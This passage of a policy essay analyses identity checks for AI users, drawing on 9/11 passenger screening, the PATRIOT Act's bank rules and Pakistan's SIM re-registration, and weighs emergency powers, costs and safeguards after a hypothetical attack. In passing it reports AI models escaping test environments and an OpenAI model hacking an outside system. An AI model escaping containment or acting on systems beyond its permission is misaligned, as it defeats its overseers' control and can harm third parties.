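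The comparison with airports is strongest for the newest and most dangerous AI abilities, because only a few companies have them, every applicant for the least restricted versions is checked, and no downloadable model is as good yet. It is weakest for ordinary chatbots, since anyone who wants to avoid one provider's check has many alternatives.

### Hijackers whom the system had flagged

On September 11, 2001, airlines were already using a system called CAPPS, under government rules, to pick out suspicious passengers. It scored each passenger and also chose some at random. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* list ten of the 19 hijackers among the passengers selected. CAPPS seems to have chosen Mohamed Atta, who flew the first plane, at random. An airline employee selected two of the ten, a pair of brothers, because he found them suspicious and one had no photo ID.

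The flags had almost no effect on the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that selection affected only a passenger's checked bags, which the airline screened for explosives or held off the plane until the passenger had boarded. Four of the ten flagged hijackers had checked no bags, according to the commission's preliminary staff statement, *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, so selection did not affect them.

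The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then set the rules, had designed this response for a bomber who would send a suitcase and stay behind. It made little sense against people who meant to die on the plane. According to the 9/11 Commission, selected passengers also had their hand luggage searched before 1997, but the FAA dropped this mainly because of concerns about discrimination and delays. A search might not have been enough anyway, since the rules in 2001 allowed knives with blades under four inches. Two of the hijackers set off two metal detectors each, and a screener let them through without finding out what had caused the alarm.

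For AI companies, this matters mainly when deciding how to respond to a flag. Anthropic may ask a flagged user for a passport, which is sensible if it suspects that a reseller is running many accounts under false names, but a poor response to a real person suspected of preparing an attack, who can show a genuine passport. In that case, the company should restrict what the model will do while somebody reads the requests. In 2001, passenger screening had no response to a flag that would have stopped a hijacker. To avoid a similar gap, a designer could write down, for each kind of flag, the harm it points to and how the response would prevent that harm.

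The same test should be applied to OpenAI's rule that applicants who fail verification keep any existing access. The rule is fair to someone who submits a blurry license, but a forged passport is evidence about the whole account, so OpenAI should review the account's activity as well as withhold the new feature. Staff who clear a flag should also have to record what triggered it, which the screener with the hand wand never established.

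The commission also found that the FAA's no-fly list had only 12 names in 2001, while other government watchlists had many thousands. It recommended that TSA do the screening itself with the larger lists, as Government Executive's *Panel urges passenger-screening plan similar to CAPPS II* (2004) reported. GAO found that TSA reduced misidentifications when it later took over the matching from the airlines, partly because it uses more personal details. AI companies keep separate records of bans, which is closer to the situation in 2001.

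### Profiles and random searches

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth*, a paper they wrote for a course at MIT, that selecting passengers by profile can be less effective than selecting the same number at random, even when a flag leads to a proper search. Passengers can usually tell when security has singled them out, so an organized group can learn which of its members the profile overlooks. Those members then face less scrutiny than they would under a random system, because the extra searches go to other people. The group can't learn whom security will overlook when selection is random. Chakrabarti and Strauss wanted the government to spend its money on better searches of all passengers.

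Martonosi and Barnett replied that this is too pessimistic. It assumes that the group has plenty of members and that the authorities never notice the links between them. A group that tests the system may also find that security picks out its members, and give up. In one of their examples, a lone attacker who goes ahead without testing has a 41 percent chance of success. If he tests first and abandons the plan when security picks him out, the chance that he attacks and succeeds falls to 32 percent.

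They still reached a similar conclusion about where to spend money. When few passengers are chosen at random, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly

*Q* = *p* + *C* × *e*

where *p* is the chance that the standard search finds the weapon, *C* is the chance that the profile picks out the attacker, and *e* is how much the closer search adds to the chance of finding the weapon. With the figures from their example, *Q* = 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.59. Raising each part by 0.10 in turn gives this:

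| Improvement | Chance of stopping the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Better standard search (*p* = 0.30) | 69% |
| Better profile (*C* = 0.70) | 65.5% |
| Better closer search (*e* = 0.75) | 65% |

The standard search is the better place to start because it applies to everyone, including attackers whom the profile misses. The formula leaves out cost, so a company that could improve its profile very cheaply might still be right to start with the profile.

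In AI, *p* corresponds to the safeguards that every account meets, such as the model's refusals and the software that blocks requests. *C* is the chance that the company flags a malicious account, and *e* is what an ID check or a human review then adds. The argument applies most directly to checks of flagged users, because users who are asked for a passport learn that something about their account looked wrong. Testing is also less risky than at an airport, since a person caught testing an AI company's rules may lose only an account, while a person caught carrying a weapon to a checkpoint may go to prison. Martonosi and Barnett's point about discouragement is therefore weaker for AI, which strengthens the case for strong safeguards on every account.

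This doesn't mean that AI companies should ask random users for ID. In the earlier invented example of a company with 10 million accounts, asking a random 1 percent for ID would reach about ten malicious users and stop six of them, but it would also refuse about 1,000 honest people.

Random review makes much more sense for approved customers, who are few and have more dangerous tools. TSA does something similar when it sends some PreCheck members through standard screening at random. If an AI company reviewed the recent work of a random 5 percent of its approved accounts each month, each account would have a 46 percent chance of at least one review within a year (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46), however respectable its owner looked. The reviews would also let the company estimate how much misuse its software misses, which it can't do by looking only at flagged accounts.

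Chakrabarti and Strauss also recommended that passengers not be able to tell when the system has flagged them. An AI company can follow this advice for monitoring, since staff can read a flagged account's requests without telling the customer. It can't do so when it refuses a request, because the customer will notice.

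## How the checks could be extended after an attack

If criminals or terrorists used AI in an attack that killed people, governments would face pressure to check the identities of many more users within weeks. No government appears to have ordered identity checks on AI users after an attack. Banks and phone companies have had to tighten their identity checks after terrorist attacks, and the time those changes took is the best guide to how long similar changes would take for AI.

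### How American banks came to check their customers

US bank regulators had tried to introduce stricter checks before September 11. In December 1998 they proposed "Know Your Customer" rules that would have required banks to learn each customer's normal activity and watch for anything unusual. One of the regulators, the FDIC, received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

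The September 11 attacks changed the politics, and President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days later, on October 26, 2001. Section 326 required the Treasury to make financial institutions verify the identity of anyone opening an account, keep records of how they did it, and compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists. Congress wanted the rules in force within a year, but banks didn't have to comply for almost two years, according to the dates in the Federal Register's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003).

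| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Bush signs the Act | October 26, 2001 | 45 (since the attacks) |
| Regulators propose rules | July 23, 2002 | 270 |
| Regulators publish the final rule | May 9, 2003 | 290 |
| Banks must comply | October 1, 2003 | 145 |

Every bank already had forms, procedures and staff for opening accounts, and an older Treasury rule set some requirements for identifying customers. But the Treasury had to write the new rule jointly with seven other regulators, and then deal with about 500 conflicting comments. Most banks liked being able to design their own programs. Some smaller banks wanted the regulators to specify which documents to accept, while credit card companies wanted no minimum requirements. Some companies selling identity technology urged the regulators to make banks use automated document checks.

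Nearly every commenter asked for time to get board approval, train staff and buy software. Their suggestions ranged from 60 days to two years. The regulators dropped some of the most burdensome requirements and gave banks 145 days.

The final rule was also easier to carry out because it didn't cover one-off services, such as cashing a check or selling a money order, and it let banks skip existing customers if they reasonably believed they knew who those customers were. Most of the checking therefore happened gradually, as people opened new accounts. An AI company could start with new accounts too, but attackers who already had accounts would keep them.

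In July 2003 the Treasury had to reopen the questions of whether banks should keep photocopies of IDs and whether they should refuse some foreign IDs, such as the cards that Mexican consulates issue to Mexicans in the United States. It received more than 34,000 comments and recommended no changes, according to ALTA's *Treasury Announces Results of PATRIOT ACT Section 326 Notice of Inquiry* (2003). The Treasury announced this decision on September 18, less than two weeks before banks had to comply. A rule for AI would raise the question of foreign documents immediately, because so many users of American chatbots live abroad.

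Section 326 probably would not have stopped the attacks that led to it. The 9/11 Commission's staff later found that the hijackers had opened American bank accounts in their own names, using passports and other documents, so they hadn't needed the gap that Congress closed.

### A faster check in Pakistan

On December 16, 2014, gunmen killed about 150 people, most of them children, at a school in Peshawar. Pakistan already required people to register SIM cards, but many were registered under false or borrowed names. On January 12, 2015, phone companies began asking the owners of about 100 million SIM cards to register again with a fingerprint. The campaign ended in mid-May, and the companies blocked more than 20 million unverified cards.

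Pakistan rechecked a whole country's phones in five months, while American regulators took nine to propose a rule. Pakistan could move quickly because the state already held most adults' fingerprints, and phone shops had begun using fingerprint readers for new SIM cards. This suggests that the timetable depends mostly on what a country has built beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic have users in well over a hundred countries and no shared database to check them against. Pakistan's speed is also little evidence that a register reduces crime, which is much less certain.

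### What the rules require in December 2026

No US law requires AI companies to verify their users' identities to prevent misuse. The newest national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee.

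None of the four layers requires customer checks. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking other systems and to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models", in the text quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This emphasis makes sense because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed escapes from test environments that no identity check would have prevented.

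The companies have since agreed to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a plan for technical controls in place by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. A company could include customer checks in its plan, but it doesn't have to, and the pledges remain voluntary. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set common standards, and those meetings would be a natural place to agree on one for verification. It mentions possible future "laws or regulations", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls that reference vague.

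The White House also has an AI task force, which adopted its charter in October. The task force plans a procedure for AI companies to report breaches, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). After an attack, these reports could warn officials sooner, whether or not the companies had verified their users.

Most of the many AI bills in Congress would regulate developers or models. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A month later, after an OpenAI model hacked an outside system, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care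 on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The bill most closely related to fake accounts would have NIST write guidance on distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that it would also bring companies together on cyber defense. Since copiers have relied on thousands of false accounts, the guidance might well recommend better account checks, but it would not be binding.

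A duty to check ordinary users is more likely to come from laws about children than from an attack. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify the age of every user, including existing account holders. State legislatures took up nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). If some of these bills become law, companies will build systems to check all their users, and a later government could ask them to collect names as well as ages.

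Bills that haven't passed by the end of the present Congress in early January 2027 will lapse. The Democrats, who then take control, are planning many more AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

### A scenario: the first days

Suppose an attack in March 2027 shuts down computers at hospitals in six US states, and investigators find signs that the attackers used an AI model to write part of the code. This attack and the reactions to it are invented, but the dated events cited below are real.

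Investigators may not know at first which model the attackers used, or whether they used their own account, a stolen one or a model on their own computers. Companies would feel pressure to act before investigators have the answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic could extend their checks within a day, because their contracts already allow them to ask for ID or withdraw access. OpenAI could extend its organization check from certain models and features to every API account. Anthropic could ask for ID from everyone whose requests its software flags as cyberattacks. Both companies already use Persona to run identity checks, and both have forms for organizations and access tiers for security work, so their engineers would mostly be changing which users see an existing prompt.

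The companies could also suspend their most permissive tiers, which cover only a small number of customers, but this would take the best tools away from defenders in the week they most need them. For example, a hospital might ask Marlpit Security, the invented Lisbon firm, whether the same attack would work there, just when the firm could no longer use the model to find out. It would be better to stop approving new customers for a few days, make existing ones sign in again with their security keys, and have staff review what every approved account did in the past month. This would catch a thief using an approved account without shutting out the other customers.

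Companies face few legal limits at this stage, though Europe's data protection law still restricts face scans, and some large customers' contracts promise notice before a change. The checks are also limited in practice because the attackers will have read about them in the news. They can finish their work before they are asked to verify their identity, or buy an account that has already passed.

The US government can also act within days, as it did in June 2026 when it blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models. A block is much quicker to impose than an identity check because the government doesn't have to decide which documents count or who hears appeals. But it affects everyone in the blocked group, including Marlpit.

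### The following weeks: emergency powers and interim rules

A president who wanted compulsory checks would probably look first at the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It allows the president to regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Trump used this law in *Executive Order 13984* (2021) to order the cloud identity proposal, relying on an emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in April 2015. If that emergency were still in force after an attack by foreign hackers, the president wouldn't need to declare a new one.

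The quickest step would be to finish the stalled cloud proposal. The public has already commented on it, so the Department of Commerce could go straight to a final rule, as long as the rule didn't depart too far from the proposal. To extend the checks to people who only use a finished model, the president would probably have to issue a new order with a wider definition. A new order could also drop the 180-day wait before Commerce can block particular foreign customers, since that wait comes from the 2021 order, not the 1977 law.

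The law's biggest limit is that it concerns foreign threats and foreign interests. If the hospital attackers were three people in Ohio, the law would give the president little basis for checking them or anyone like them.

The law also exempts "informational materials", so presidents cannot use it to block books, films and news. In September 2020 a federal judge relied partly on this exemption when he blocked a ban on new downloads of TikTok. A foreign user could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. The argument would be weaker against an identity check than against a ban, because the user could still get the answers after showing ID.

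Courts don't always act that quickly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 law doesn't authorize tariffs, about a year after President Trump began using it to impose them. Importers can ask for their money back after such a ruling, but a refund wouldn't remedy an unlawful identity check. If one ran for a year, companies would have collected millions of passport photos by then.

Another quick tool is an interim final rule, such as the November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed it for public inspection on November 16 and it took effect on November 19. Those three days don't include the time officials spent writing it. Even this fast rule allowed extra time in some cases, giving existing data centers 90 days to get a license and shipments already on their way a conditional 30-day allowance.

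An agency usually has to show "good cause" for skipping public comment, such as the danger of waiting. Export rules are largely exempt from this requirement and from much of the ordinary court review, which makes them tempting to use. But they cover only what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so a rule requiring every American to show ID to use a chatbot would need a different legal basis.

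Two decisions of January 13, 2022 suggest what limits the Supreme Court might place on emergency rules. The justices let the government require vaccination for staff at health facilities that take federal funds, and accepted its reasons for issuing that interim rule without prior public comment. On the same day they blocked an emergency rule on vaccination or testing for large employers, because they thought Congress probably hadn't given the agency such broad power. An emergency may therefore allow an agency to skip public comment, but it can't give the agency power that Congress never granted. No current law clearly lets an agency order AI companies to identify their American users.

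### Later: a statute, a shared ban list or licensing

Congress could supply that authority. It passed the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and it might move as fast after another large attack. The regulations would take longer. If they took as long as the bank rule, companies would not have to comply with a law passed in spring 2027 until early 2029. Congress could shorten this delay by having one agency write the rules instead of eight, setting minimum requirements in the law itself, and applying it at first only to new accounts and a short list of dangerous model abilities. A law that required everyone to identify themselves before using an ordinary chatbot would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

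Congress might also allow or require a shared list of banned users. Companies already share technical signs of attacks, but they are careful about sharing names, partly because a person wrongly named could sue. The 2021 order asked officials to recommend ways for cloud companies to share information, including protection from liability beyond what the law then offered. Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act already lets banks tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow its conditions.

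A shared ban list would need a single operator. If OpenAI and Anthropic each turned passport numbers into codes with their own secret keys, the same passport would give two different codes. One body would have to hold a common key, compare the codes and tell companies whether a person is on the list. That body would be an obvious target for hackers and for governments that wanted to add names. The privacy-protecting credentials that some researchers propose would make a shared ban even harder, because they are designed to prevent companies from recognizing that they are dealing with the same person. The list could be limited to people banned for attempted serious harm after a human review, with a reason and an end date for each ban and one place to appeal.

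Licensing could apply to developers or to users. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill that would license developers. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that could grant or refuse permission to work on advanced AI and would have full access to the companies' facilities. The worst offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Its licensing rules would not cover users, so they would not affect an attacker with an account at a licensed company.

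A closer precedent for licensing users is the law Congress passed in June 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people the previous autumn. Under that law, the FBI screens people before they may handle the most dangerous germs and toxins. This works because those people number in the thousands and nearly all of them work for institutions the government can inspect. The same is roughly true of customers who use AI to test power grids or design experiments with dangerous viruses, but not of everyone who uses AI to write software.

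### How much work it would be to check 500 million people

Suppose a company with 500 million users decides to verify all of them in 30 days. Stripe, a payments company that also sells identity checks, has advertised document and selfie checks at $1.50 each, so checking every user once would cost $750 million. A customer this large would no doubt pay less per check, but the total would still be high.

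*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) is a good independent test of the failure rate. It tested five products on 3,991 people. One product worked about equally well for every demographic group but wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of people, plus or minus 4.5 points. Persona's rate may be quite different. At 10.5 percent, the company would wrongly reject 52.5 million people on the first attempt, and the margin of error alone gives a range of 30 to 75 million.

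If everyone who failed tried again with the same chance, about 5.5 million would fail twice (500 million × 0.105²). Suppose each of them then got a ten-minute review by a person who works 1,700 hours a year:

| Users who take the check | Cost of both attempts | Honest users who fail once | Honest users who fail twice | Reviewers needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 million | $829 million | 52.5 million | 5.5 million | About 6,500 |
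| 10 percent | $83 million | 5.25 million | 551,000 | About 650 |
| 1 percent | $8.3 million | 525,000 | 55,000 | About 65 |

The calculation probably overstates how many people would pass on the second attempt. A person whose passport photo is 12 years old will look just as different from it the next day. In the worst case, everyone who failed once would fail again, and the company would need about 62,000 reviewers for a month. The calculation also assumes that everybody has a document to show and wants to show it.

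Money is therefore not the main obstacle for a company of this size. The software would have to handle an average of 193 people a second, and far more at busy hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so they would compete for the same capacity if both widened their checks in the same week. A fault at Persona could also lock out users of both. Reviewers are harder to find quickly than computers, and people hired in a hurry to look at passports are a security risk. Criminals would also send millions of emails asking people to "verify your account" on a fake website while the real companies were sending similar emails.

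Spreading the work over a year would bring the average down to about 16 people a second and the number of reviewers to about 540. That pace is reasonable for new accounts, but it gives up most of the speed that was the reason for acting. Checking 1 percent of users in a month is feasible, so after an attack the company should spend its first days choosing that 1 percent carefully.

### Keys, foreign users and downloaded models

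Much AI use is automated. An API key may stay in a hospital's booking system or an online shop for years without anyone looking at it. Marlpit's code-checking tool runs overnight using such a key. If the AI company cut off every key without a verified owner, some of these products would fail immediately, and the employee who created the key may have left long ago. If it left the keys active, attackers could keep using stolen ones.

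It would be safer to start by putting stricter safeguards on all unverified keys, to block requests for exploits while still allowing ordinary ones. The company could then give owners a deadline to verify and replace their keys. Replacing them is as important as verifying, because a thief's copy of the old key works until the company cancels it. The 90 days that data centers received in November 2026 might be a sensible deadline for most businesses, with a much shorter one for accounts that have reduced refusals.

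US emergency law can reach foreign users more easily than anyone else, but their documents and names vary so much that they are also the hardest to check. Other governments may object if American companies collect their citizens' face scans under an American emergency order, and some might respond with their own rules. European customers who found the process humiliating or slow could move to a Chinese or European model.

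Attackers have the strongest reason to switch models, and they can switch to open-weight ones. If an AI rule took 23 months, as section 326 did for banks, and open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind in hacking, the ability used in the attack would be available in downloadable models for well over a year before companies had to comply. A rule that slow can protect against the dangerous abilities of 2029, but it would come too late for those of 2027. Only checks that companies can widen within weeks would help against the 2027 abilities.

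### Whether to write the rules before an attack

Rules for extending the checks would probably be better if they were written before an attack. Officials could choose the documents, test the software on a small group and hire reviewers without rushing. People who stand to lose from the checks, such as refugees, journalists and small security firms, would have time to object and would be heard. Agencies could collect public comments in advance and wouldn't have to rely on the "good cause" exception to skip them. Companies could also decide now, at little expense, which customers a wider check should reach first.

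A serious reply from critics is that a prepared measure is easier to use. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government gained powers in each crisis of the twentieth century and gave back only some of them. The bank checks fit this pattern fairly well. The public overwhelmingly rejected the 1998 proposal, and less than three years later an attack made a version of the idea acceptable. The later version had narrower monitoring requirements, so the critics had achieved something. Even so, an existing, detailed plan for checking every AI user could be adopted after an event that such checks would never have prevented. Officials might also use the data for other purposes, such as finding immigrants or people who had asked about abortion.

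Both sides have a point, and the sensible compromise is to prepare a small measure. It could cover accounts with access to the most dangerous abilities, accounts that show signs of resale, and new API customers, but not ordinary chat. Critics would still have to trust that nobody would widen it later, though three safeguards would reduce the need for that trust.

The checks could begin only after an agency found three things: the attackers used a model through a company's account, the model gave them help they couldn't have got from a downloadable one, and the proposed check would have applied to their account. If the hospital attackers had used a hospital supplier's stolen key, the third condition would not be met, and the government would have to look at the security of keys instead. These findings may take months, so the plan could allow stricter checks for 30 days without them.

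The checks could expire after six months unless Congress voted to continue them. Expiry dates have a mixed record. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times, changed it after the public learned how the government was using it, and let it lapse in March 2020. The Act's money-laundering title, which contains section 326, had a weaker safeguard, a fast procedure that Congress could use from late 2004 to end the whole title. Congress repealed that procedure in December 2004 without using it. President Trump based the 2021 cloud order on an emergency declared almost six years earlier. An expiry date therefore works best when the measure ends by default and renewing it requires a recorded vote rather than only the president's signature.

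Companies could publish monthly figures on refusals, appeals and confirmed attackers stopped by the check. If they first applied the check to a random half of the affected accounts, comparing the two halves would show whether it reduced misuse. When Congress voted on renewal, it would then have some evidence, which it largely lacked for the bank rule. If the figures showed thousands of refugees locked out and hardly any attackers stopped, an extension would be much harder to defend.

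The law would also have to specify what happens to the data when the checks end. A company can stop asking for identification and still hold 5 million passport photos, so companies and their contractors should have to delete what they collected by the expiry date, except for records that investigators need in a named case.
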